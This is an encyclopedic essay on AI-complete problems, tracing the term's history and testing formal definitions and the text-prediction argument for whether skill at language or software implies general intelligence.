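# AI-complete problems, and whether competence in language or software implies general ability

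## What AI-complete means and what people infer from it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require a machine as generally able as a person. More exactly, any system that could solve an AI-complete problem could also solve every other problem people solve by thinking. Understanding language and interpreting images are the standard examples. A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, though informally people use the two terms interchangeably.

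If a task is AI-complete, meaning that it requires general intelligence, people infer that a machine that can do it has general intelligence and ought to be able to do any other intellectual task. People now argue this way that chatbots have general ability because they use language fluently, and that AI systems could run a company because they write good software.

### History of the term

"AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others. A footnote in Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credits Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT, with carrying the idea over to AI. Mallery, a political scientist at MIT's AI laboratory, was explaining why computers were still poor readers of political texts. Programs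 of the time could count the words in a speech and identify the values it emphasized, but they could not tell which side the speaker favored, because that requires understanding whole sentences. Mallery wrote that such understanding was AI-complete and that its full solution "may be quite distant". The footnote defines the term as equal in difficulty to "the central AI problem", which is making computers as intelligent as people.

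Mallery didn't say when the term was coined, but it was in circulation by 1987, when Erik Mueller used it in his dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles. The dissertation was about DAYDREAMER, a program that invented scenarios by drawing on a store of remembered experiences. *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) had already presented the program. Mueller concluded that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and he explained the term much as a complexity theorist would, saying that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others.

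The term reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, which added an entry for it in March 1991. The 1996 wording, reproduced in Cool Jargon of the Day's *AI-complete*, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, and glosses this as "just too hard". In 1992, Stuart Shapiro gave AI-complete tasks their own section in an encyclopedia article on the field. A later revision of his article, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls a research area AI-complete when solving its problem "is equivalent to" producing a generally intelligent program.

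These definitions differ slightly. If a problem "presupposes" general intelligence, it cannot be solved without it. If the two are "equivalent", general intelligence would also be enough to solve the problem. Inferring general ability from success at a task requires only that general intelligence be necessary for the task, which is harder to establish than that it is sufficient.

### Why vision and language looked separable

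The Jargon File gives two examples, "The Vision Problem" (building a system that sees as well as a human) and "The Natural Language Problem" (building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human). The editors write that both "may appear to be modular", but that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require. They kept this sentence for over a decade and updated the year given for "so far", which is 1993 in one surviving copy of the *AI-complete* entry and 2003 in the version on Raymond's website.

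Vision and language are difficult to treat as self-contained modules when the input does not settle the answer. A dark patch on a road may be a shadow, a puddle or a hole, and a driver tells them apart using information from outside the patch, such as the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of the car in front. An engineer of the 1970s might well have thought of vision and language as modules that one team could build and hand to another, because vision has a clear input, an image, and what seems a clear output, a list of the objects in it, while language has a grammar and a dictionary.

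To help computers understand language, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale gave them "scripts", stock descriptions of everyday situations. The restaurant script included steps such as sitting down, reading the menu and ordering, and a program interpreted a story about a restaurant by fitting its words into the script's slots. This worked for stories that resembled an existing script. Mallery reported that the Yale systems never grew beyond small, hand-built worlds, because a program could interpret only what its background knowledge covered. Expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from specialists, had a similar weakness. They failed in situations their programmers had not anticipated and had no means of recovering, a problem researchers called brittleness.

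Shapiro generalised from this experience. He argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, so "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system". His other cases vary in strength. A robot must be able to solve problems and learn because it has to cope with new circumstances. The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence if someone sent it to school, so learning is more a route to general intelligence than a sign of it. Interpreting an image may also need general intelligence, he wrote, if we take "interpreting" broadly enough.

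The record of the 1970s and 1980s supports the claim that language needs broad knowledge, but that claim is weaker than what the label "AI-complete" implies. Knowing a lot about restaurants, law and weather is not obviously the same as being able to plan a year's work or notice that a business is failing. The systems that failed also all relied on knowledge that people had to write by hand, so their failure doesn't show what a system could do if it acquired the knowledge some other way.

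### Terms for the machines and for the ability

Today the argument is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces text. Developers first train it on next-token prediction, where a token is a word or word fragment. The network assigns a probability to each token that might follow a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that did follow. After "The capital of Norway is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Oslo". Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

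Part of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This is easiest when a computer can score the attempts automatically, for example by running tests on a program. A marketing plan is harder to score because its worth may not be clear for a year.

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it on a computer, and uses the result or error message to decide what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A score of 80% means that the model got 80% of those tasks right under those conditions, and any broader claim about its ability is an extrapolation.

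General intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means here the ability to do any intellectual task that a capable person can do. This definition is based on performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do. It is also demanding, because a system would have to do tasks that different people specialize in, such as drafting a patent, diagnosing a rare disease and auditing a bank, and no single person can do all of these.

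### The inference in steps

Let X be the task that a model has apparently mastered and Y some other task that interests us.

1. Only a generally intelligent system can do X.
2. This model does X.
3. So this model is generally intelligent.
4. So this model can do Y.

The argument is valid, so if its two premises are true, its conclusions must be true. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, just as Ana must have a ticket if she is in the hall and only ticket-holders are in the hall. Step 4 follows from the definition of general intelligence, provided that Y is an intellectual task that a capable person can do.

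However, one can reject the first premise, and the definition makes this easier than it looks. If general intelligence is the ability to do everything people can do by thinking, then premise 1 means that nothing can do X unless it can also do Y and everything else. A single system that can do X but not Y would refute it, so anyone who doubts that the model can do Y has a reason to doubt premise 1 too. Shapiro gives an example of how people tend to respond once a program can do a task. James Slagle's program SAINT was the first to solve integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students, and it counted as AI research. Once products on the market could do much more, many people stopped regarding such programs as AI.

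So premise 1 needs support that doesn't depend on our hopes or doubts about Y. That support often comes from experience with people. Those who write or program well are usually capable of much else, and we are used to judging strangers on such evidence. But a machine may reach the same result in a different way. Mallery observed that expert systems reproduced the outward behaviour of experts but not their way of solving problems, and Shapiro described a branch of AI that will use any technique that accomplishes the task, including some that a generally intelligent being would probably not use.

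An argument based on what the task requires would be better support, because it would apply to every machine, however it was built. *AI-Complete*, an entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R in the wiki of a forum for AI safety research, gives an argument of this kind. It says that translation has often been considered AI-complete because understanding arbitrary constructions in a language seems to require broad general knowledge. This argument depends on the constructions being arbitrary.

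### Most cases and all cases

A translator working from English into Chinese can handle most sentences in a business letter, such as "The meeting starts at nine," with vocabulary, grammar and some feeling for tone. "My cousin signed the papers" is harder, because Chinese has eight words for cousin and no everyday word that covers them all. The choice depends on the cousin's sex, whether the cousin is older or younger than the speaker, and which side of the family they come from. This information may appear earlier in the text, or the translator may have to infer it from details such as who stood to inherit the house. With enough sentences like this, a translator might need to know something about almost any subject.

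The case for calling translation AI-complete rests on the cousin sentences, but the evidence that a machine can translate usually comes from a sample made up mostly of nine o'clock sentences. "Does X" then means "handles every case that a human expert could handle" in premise 1 and "handles most cases" in premise 2, so the argument is invalid. If "does X" means translating most sentences in both premises, premise 2 may well be true, but we lose the reason for believing premise 1. Requiring the machine to translate every sentence that an expert could manage makes premise 1 more plausible, but premise 2 becomes very hard to establish.

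Computer scientists make a related distinction between algorithms and heuristics. An algorithm, as Mallery defines it, gives the correct result in every case for which it is defined; a heuristic is a rule of thumb that succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A good heuristic may be enough for practical purposes, but small failure rates add up over long work. Suppose a system translates 99% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent. In a 400-sentence contract, it will make four mistakes on average, and one of them may be in the sentence that says who pays. The chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%.

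Showing that a system handles all cases is difficult for two reasons. First, no test covers them all. Mallery made this point about expert systems, which were too large for anyone to prove correct. Developers could only compare outputs with known results, and unless they had tried every possible input, they were guessing future performance from past performance. Second, for some tasks nobody can say precisely what success is. Shapiro pointed out that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there cannot be any for programs either.

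A reasonable standard is that the system does about as well as a good expert across the whole range of cases, including the hard ones, and recovers from its errors about as well. Demanding perfection would be unfair, because human translators also make mistakes and some uses of "cousin" stay ambiguous whatever the translator does.

The inference also has a weaker form, without the word "only", in which success at X makes success at Y more likely but does not guarantee it, because systems good at X tend to be good at Y. This form requires a correlation between the two abilities and some reason to expect it to hold for the next system and for the particular Y in question, but X need not be AI-complete. Much of what people say about current models makes better sense in this form.

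### Two current versions

In the first current version, X is language and Y is any intellectual task. A model trained to predict text has to predict text about everything, including chemistry, grief and tax law, and on this view it can do that well only by acquiring the abilities of the people who wrote the text. The gap between most cases and all cases applies here too, because a model could predict text well on average and still fail to predict the few words that a hard piece of reasoning depends on.

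In the second, X is writing software and Y is running a company. Programmers must work out what a customer wants, break a large job into parts, find their own mistakes and keep a complicated thing working while it changes. Managers must do all of this too. Some AI companies have bet heavily that coding will lead to everything else. Here "does X" can mean passing the tests on a well-specified programming problem or doing everything a senior engineer does in a year, including deciding what not to build.

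Different kinds of evidence bear on these arguments. Formal theory could in principle prove premise 1 for a precisely defined task, and Yampolskiy tries to formalize AI-completeness in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, but such a proof would not tell us whether any actual model does X. The historical record can refute premise 1 for a particular task if it includes a system that did that task and little else, but it cannot show that the same will be true of the next task.

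Brain studies can show whether language and reasoning are separable in people. If they are, fluent language doesn't prove reasoning even in humans, although a neural network may be organised differently. Two other kinds of evidence bear on the modest version of the inference. Statistics on many models measure how strongly abilities correlate, and experiments that train a model on one skill and test it on another measure whether learning the first causes a change in the second.

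The remaining evidence concerns Y directly. Samples of paid work show whether models can do parts of people's jobs, usually parts short enough to grade. Simulated companies require a long series of decisions, in which early mistakes can cause harm later, but the simulated customers and suppliers are only as difficult as the designers made them. Trials in real shops or firms involve real customers, but there are few of them, and when the organizers step in to correct a mistake, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

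## Formal definitions and what they prove

In complexity theory, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient procedure can turn every other problem in the class into it. Several researchers have tried to define "AI-complete" just as exactly. If they succeeded, they could prove that only a generally intelligent system can do a particular task, rather than assume it.

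### NP-completeness

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Other methods take 2ⁿ steps, so adding one to n doubles the work. Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) gives the example of a program that runs for 2ⁿ hours, which finishes in about 43 days when n is 10 and in about 120 years when n is 20. Theorists call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n.

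NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, even if finding a solution is very hard. Sudoku is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check. Nearly all theorists assume that some problems in NP cannot be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved it, as Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

A reduction turns instances of one problem into instances of another. Suppose a school must fit 40 exams into three days so that no student has two exams on the same day. We can turn this into the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of statements can be marked true or false in a way that meets a list of conditions. Each exam gets three statements, one for each day, such as "Physics is on Monday". One condition per exam requires at least one of its statements to be true. For each pair of exams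 that share a student, three more conditions forbid putting both on the same day. That makes 120 statements and at most 2,380 conditions, and any solution gives the school a timetable. The program that writes out the conditions only restates the problem and doesn't search for a timetable.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because no program can decide every case of it.

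A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Suppose a reduction takes n² steps on an input of n symbols, so its output is at most n² symbols long. A solver that takes m³ steps on an input of m symbols then takes at most (n²)³ = n⁶ steps on that output. The total is at most n² + n⁶ steps, which is slow but still polynomial. Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete. Theorists could then prove that another problem in NP was complete by reducing satisfiability to it, and they have since done this, directly or through intermediate problems, for thousands of problems in physics, biology and industry.

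### Yampolskiy's human oracle

To copy this scheme, a theory of AI-completeness needs a class to take the place of NP. Yampolskiy defines one with an oracle, a black box that answers every instance of some problem in one step. His "human oracle" is a function that takes in a string of text and returns another, with people inside doing the work. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all minds. An AI problem is one that a human oracle can solve, and three definitions follow:

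- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm converts any AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if an oracle for it would let a computer solve some AI-complete problem in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-easy if an oracle for some AI problem would let a computer solve it in polynomial time.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell the two apart. He argues that the test is an AI problem because human oracles perform at a human level by definition. To meet the second condition, he converts any problem the oracle can solve into a Turing test, with the problem's input as the judge's question and its output as the expected answer. He then reduces the Turing test to answering questions, and answering questions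 to understanding speech, since text-to-speech software can read any written question aloud. Chess does not qualify because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information.

He classes programming as AI-hard. For any remark a judge makes in a Turing test, one could ask a machine to write a program that replies as an average person would, so a machine that could complete every programming assignment would pass the test. Programming isn't AI-complete by his definition, because it includes assignments that people may be unable to do, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test. The reduction is the closest thing to a formal basis for inferring general ability from skill at software, but it concerns a machine that can write every program anyone could describe. That includes a program that convincingly imitates a person, which a model that writes good payroll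 software may be far from able to write.

### A diagnosis in a Turing test

Suppose a hospital has a machine that passes the Turing test and wants a diagnosis from it. The patient has been tired for months and has lost weight. Her skin has darkened, her blood pressure is low, and a blood test shows low sodium and high potassium. A good physician would suspect Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The reduction has three steps:

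1. A program copies the patient's record into a message and adds, "You are a hospital physician. What is the most likely diagnosis?"
2. The judge sends the message to the contestant.
3. The program copies the name of the disease from the reply.

The program does no medical reasoning, so a correct reply would be the contestant's work. But an ordinary Turing test doesn't require the reply to be correct. Most people would say that they have no idea and that she should see a doctor, so a machine could give the same answer and pass without knowing any medicine. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't solve this problem, because HumanBest can solve whatever any person can solve, whereas a contestant normally has to resemble only one person.

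The reduction works if the machine has to be indistinguishable from a good physician and the judge knows enough medicine to tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible one. Since it must also work for patents, bridges and tax returns, the test needs experts from every field, both as judges and as the people the machine is compared with. It can't restrict topic, message length or time. Later questions must also be able to refer to earlier ones, because otherwise, Yampolskiy notes, even a machine like IBM's Watson, which did well against human champions on the quiz show Jeopardy!, could handle the questions.

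A five-minute Turing test is too short to establish general ability. At 40 words a minute, a judge can type 200 words in that time, while a hospital record may run to thousands. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, forecast how a machine would do in conversations of that length in the year 2000. He expected it to deceive an ordinary questioner three times in ten, as Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human*. A machine could do that and still fail every medical question, as long as few questioners asked one.

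The demanding version of the test, an unrestricted one with experts, is complete because any other problem can be posed as a question in it. This proof doesn't show whether translation, or any other narrower task, is complete. Philosophers also dispute what passing the test would mean. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes the conventional wisdom among philosophers that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, and tries to reconcile that view with the strong contrary intuition.

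### A class without an exact definition

NP has a mathematical definition, but the class of problems people can solve depends on which people we mean, how long they have and what tools they may use. Yampolskiy lets the people inside the oracle use a computer only to convert formats, for example to play a video that arrives as a string of digits, because a person with a computer can solve more than a person without one. He sets no limit on time or paper. This matters because a person with enough pencils and paper could carry out any computer's steps by hand, as Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013) point out in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*.

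Without a limit, the class includes every problem that a computer could solve, however long it took. That class has no complete problem under polynomial-time reductions, because for every computable problem there are others that take vastly longer.

With a limit, such as one human lifetime, people can handle inputs only up to some maximum length, so a finite table could list the right answer to each. Aaronson uses such a table to argue that passing the Turing test is computable. If no conversation needs more than, say, 10²⁰ bits to convince a judge, a table with a good next reply for every possible conversation would pass. The table would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. He also doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of any length, since human conversational capacity is finite. But reductions depend on the difference between polynomial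 and exponential time, which is defined only for inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply when input length is capped.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", still thought AI-completeness was a worthwhile idea. In *AI-completeness* (2007), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he admitted that nobody had proved anything AI-complete. His candidate was the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A machine that could do this, and could also find examples when a sentence claims that something exists, could solve any problem expressible in that logic, including problems in set theory.

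However, no computer program can decide validity in every case. Shipman (2007), replying in *AI-completeness*, therefore called the candidate AI-hard, and said it would be AI-complete only if the version of Church's thesis about human beings were false, meaning that people could solve problems no computer can. Otherwise the candidate is harder than anything people can do, so it falls outside the class.

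Yampolskiy published his proofs after this exchange, but they use a class of problems defined by what people can solve. Šekrst wrote in 2020 that AI-complete problems still had no complete mathematical formalization. Nobody has proved a task complete for a mathematically defined class of human-solvable problems.

### Reductions that do all the work

A reduction shows something about a machine's ability only if the machine does the hard part of the computation. Aaronson illustrates this with a waterfall. Some philosophers have argued that almost any physical process can count as a computation if we label its states suitably, so a waterfall could be said to play chess. To use it that way, we would have to encode a chess position in the water at the top and read a good move from the water at the bottom. Aaronson conjectures that any program able to do the encoding and decoding could play equally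 good chess without the waterfall.

Theorists met the same difficulty when they looked for the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently (in polynomial time). A reduction that can use polynomial time can solve the original problem without the oracle, so every problem in P counts as complete. Theorists therefore allowed only weaker reductions. One common kind has a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n, which is too little to store the input.

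Yampolskiy's definition has this weakness too. Suppose that efficient programs can do everything people do by thinking, as many AI researchers hope. Then a polynomial-time converter could diagnose the patient itself and report the result by asking an oracle that recognizes even numbers about 2 if she has Addison's disease and about 3 if she doesn't. Checking whether a number is even would then be AI-complete, and so would chess. The definition separates hard problems from trivial ones only as long as no efficient program can do what people do. Allowing only weaker reductions would fix this, and the diagnosis example would still work because its converter only copies text.

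The same check is useful outside theory. A manager might run a company by giving a coding model hundreds of exact specifications, such as "email every customer whose invoice is 30 days late". The model may complete all of them, but the manager has decided which customers to chase, what to sell and when to stop. In this reduction from running a company to writing software, the manager is the converter and has done much of the work of running the company.

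### Every case, including the strange ones

A solver for a complete problem can be used to solve every problem in the class only if it handles every instance. Reductions often produce instances that rarely occur in practice. To reduce diagnosis to translation, for example, one could write an English story containing two patients' records, a man's and a woman's, and end it with "My cousin is the one with Addison's disease." The Chinese word for cousin depends on the cousin's sex, so a translator who always chooses the right word must work out which record shows the disease. A program could then get the diagnosis from a perfect translator's choice of word. This supports the old belief that translation is AI-hard, but business letters don't contain puzzles like this one, and a good human translator would probably ask the client which patient was meant.

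Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly. If one ordinary question in a thousand is a full medical case, the model could get every such case wrong and lower its score by only a tenth of a percentage point. The diagnosis reduction sends it only medical cases, so we can't infer how it will do on those cases from its average score on ordinary questions.

A 2003 definition by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, which Yampolskiy and Šekrst both summarise, makes the dependence on ordinary cases explicit. It defines an AI problem as having a probability distribution over its instances. A program solves the problem if, within a time limit, it answers instances drawn from that distribution correctly with at least a stated probability. The problem counts as hard if no current program can do this and AI researchers agree that finding one is hard. This standard is realistic, but a program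 that succeeds under one distribution may not succeed under the distribution that a reduction produces.

Learning theory has the same restriction. Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 that, if the true rule is one of |H| candidates, then

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any candidate that fits them all is right on at least 1 − ε of new cases. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, that comes to about 14,000 examples, which is surprisingly few. But the new cases must come from the same distribution as the examples. Aaronson considers this the theorem's most serious drawback, and says that it describes a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems better than it describes Einstein.

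### Measuring the work instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if we measure how much human help a problem needs instead of asking whether it is complete. Shahaf and Amir had already proposed this in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007). For each method, they measured the human's work and the machine's work separately.

Crouser and colleagues retell one of their examples. A computer must label n items, and each label depends on whether the item's value is above or below a cut-off that only a person can recognise. The items might be photographs ranked by brightness, some of them too dark to print. The computer alone can only guess the cut-off, and a person working alone must look at every photograph. If they work together, the computer sorts the photographs and asks the person about the middle one. The answer determines the labels for half of the photographs, and the computer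 repeats the process with the remaining half. Labelling a million photographs this way takes about 20 questions.

Šekrst describes how the work done by the human and the machine grows in two standard AI problems. In reading printed or handwritten text, the human's work is likely to stay constant however long the text is, while the machine's grows polynomially. In a Turing test of n sentences, the human's work grows with n, because the person has to supply the replies. If the person can't remember the conversation, the machine must resend all of it each time, so a 100-sentence test requires sending 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences. If we count the person's reading time, the work for both grows with n².

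People are not perfect oracles. Shahaf and Amir also considered versions in which the person takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or does better for a reward. Crouser and colleagues add that people tire, get bored and may need to ask a question back, which an oracle can't do.

These amounts of human work are for particular methods. If someone found a method for translation that needed no human help, the amount for translation would fall to zero, but the amount for diagnosis would not change unless we also had a reduction between the two. Shahaf and Amir's approach can therefore represent machines mastering one problem at a time, which a strict reading of AI-completeness rules out.

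Šekrst gives another reason to doubt that solving an AI-complete problem would settle the question of general intelligence. She writes that a computational solution would certainly count as weak AI, meaning a system that simulates understanding, but that we still wouldn't know whether the system really understood. That doubt doesn't affect a definition of general intelligence based on performance.

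Šekrst argues that we don't need exact solutions to AI-complete problems and may reach strong AI with approximate ones. The travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, yet people find routes close to the best known. Finding the right settings for even a three-node neural network is also NP-complete, yet engineers train far larger networks with good results.

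That may be so, but reductions don't generally preserve approximate solutions. In the exam example, a solver that met 99% of the 2,380 conditions would break about 24 of them. Each broken condition would mean that an exam has no day or that some student has two exams that clash. Similarly, a system that does one AI-complete task well enough for practical use won't necessarily do another well enough.

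### A claimed proof of the opposite

Some researchers have used complexity theory to argue that machines can't learn to behave like people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails.

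Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with what a person did in it. She must use them to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour in new situations. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as the situations get larger, and her method only has to succeed with a probability that doesn't shrink too fast either. They prove that even this task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is intractable.

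The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. The problem supplies sample inputs, each paired with a yes or no, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for learning, we could give it the samples and test the program it produced. A program that did noticeably better than a coin toss would mean that the first case holds, and repeated failure would point to the second. Since no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, she can't have an efficient method for learning either.

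Guerzhoy objects that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Dr Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on arbitrary data. If AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution, the reduction works, but the theorem then shows only that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently, which was well known. If it means learning from human behaviour, the reduction doesn't apply.

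Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be wrong by applying it to other tasks. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same argument "proves" that no machine could learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so. It would also "prove" that no machine could learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake resembles calling a particular satisfiability puzzle hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when some puzzles, such as those in which every condition mentions at most two statements, are easy.

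This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Van Rooij and colleagues draw a conclusion about the data that people actually produce from a result about the worst possible data. The argument from AI-completeness to general ability has the opposite weakness, because people generalize from good results on ordinary cases to every case.

A repaired proof might focus on the parts of human behaviour that are hardest to learn. For example, people can follow an algorithm to encrypt messages with a secret random key, and nobody could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy objects that this isn't a natural or interesting learning problem, and that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional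 networks, whose design suits natural images, learn from photographs much more easily than a blind search would.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Aaronson saw little hope of proving a limit of this kind, even if one exists, because theorists can't yet prove that NP contains problems no efficient method can solve. Any proof about human behaviour would need a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which the theory of AI-completeness also lacks.

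## The argument from predicting text

Complexity theory leaves open whether language is AI-complete, but there is a less formal argument that it is. People write down the results of all kinds of thinking, including proofs, diagnoses, court judgments and commentaries on chess games. Anyone who could always predict the next word of a proof would have to be able to work out the proof, and the same is true of diagnoses and judgments. So a perfect predictor of text would need every ability that went into writing it.

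No current model predicts perfectly, so much depends on how far the argument survives when a model predicts very well on average.

### Cross-entropy and the entropy of English

To score a predictor, researchers take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next and charge it log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits and 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The average charge over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

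L = (1/N) × [log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + … + log₂(1/p_N)]

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains the bits as the number of yes-or-no questions an equivalent model would need to reach the answer. Next-token training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, L.

The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My favourite colour is" will end. The lowest average loss any predictor can reach is the entropy of the text, and a predictor reaches it only if its probabilities match the true ones.

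Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text one character at a time. He could only place it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character because, as the computer scientist Matt Mahoney explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, many sets of probabilities could have led to the same guesses. Shannon's alphabet had 26 letters and a space, so the entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, if every character were equally likely. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next character instead, and concluded that the entropy was at most 1.3 bits. Mahoney thinks this is too high, because people overestimate the chances of rare events, and estimates about 1 bit.

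### Compression as a test of intelligence

A good text predictor can also compress text well. A method called arithmetic coding stores a text in almost exactly as many bits as the predictor's total log loss (base 2) on that text. A second copy of the predictor can then recover the text from those bits. At 1 bit per character, a billion characters fit into 125 megabytes.

Mahoney argues that compressing text is AI-hard. Suppose a machine could compute the probability P of any string of text, including any conversation. To answer a question q, it could work out the probability of each possible answer a:

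P(a | q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

A program that knew the probability of every answer a person might give could pick its answers with those probabilities, and no judge in a Turing test could tell it from a person. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that ideal compression is even harder than passing the test. A contestant can do well by always giving the most likely answer, whereas an ideal compressor needs the right probability for every answer. Compression also avoids a weakness of the ordinary Turing test, which is that a machine can say it knows no medicine. A program that compresses hospital records has to predict what the physicians wrote.

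Marcus Hutter, who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia, gives a more general argument in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Acting well requires predicting what will happen, and predicting requires finding regularities, which is also how a compressor saves space. The digits 14159… look random until one recognizes them as the decimals of π, and then a short program can replace a thousand of them. Contestants must count their program's size toward the total, because otherwise they could hide the whole text inside it.

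One of Hutter's examples is a Wikipedia sentence that gives the number of types of reference, followed by a list of them. If the number, "two", is removed, a reader has to count the types to fill it in. A predictor that can count will do better on this text, even though the text doesn't mention counting.

For a while, enthusiasts treated Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 bits per character as the threshold for AI. Baldrson's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* reported in 2007 that Alexander Ratushnyak had compressed 100 million characters of Wikipedia to 1.319 bits each, and that the next winner would probably reach human performance. Compressors have since gone well below 1.3 bits. The Hutter Prize record is about 116 megabytes for a file of a billion characters, or 0.93 bits per character, under rules that allow a program one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. A program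 that runs within those limits is plainly not generally intelligent.

This shows that an average close to the human range can come from methods that have little to do with reasoning. Ben G (2007) made a similar point in reply to Mahoney on a mailing list. He accepted compression as a test for advanced general intelligence, but compared improving existing compressors step by step to trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks. The result doesn't refute Mahoney's argument, which concerns ideal compression. The line was also only the upper end of Shannon's range, about a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and markup, and Mahoney notes that nobody had measured how well people predict that file.

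### The last fraction of a bit

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applies the argument to neural networks. Branwen wrote it after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. He describes what a network learns as its loss falls from 8 bits per character, the level before it has learned anything. The loss drops to about 5 bits when the network learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that spaces come every few letters, and to 3 or 4 when it learns which words exist. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense.

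After that, even large improvements in understanding reduce the loss only slightly. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that doesn't know which pronoun goes with Janelle and picks "he" or "she" at random adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence has about 70 characters, so this is less than 0.02 bits per character. Wrongly calling someone dead who was alive ten sentences earlier adds even less. Branwen took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character and concluded that the remaining gap, a few tenths of a bit, contained nearly everything we would call thinking.

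He also explains why a network might learn to think instead of memorizing. A small table of sums takes up less room in a network than a general method of addition. But the internet contains far too many sums for any table, so with enough data the general method becomes the more compact way to reduce the loss.

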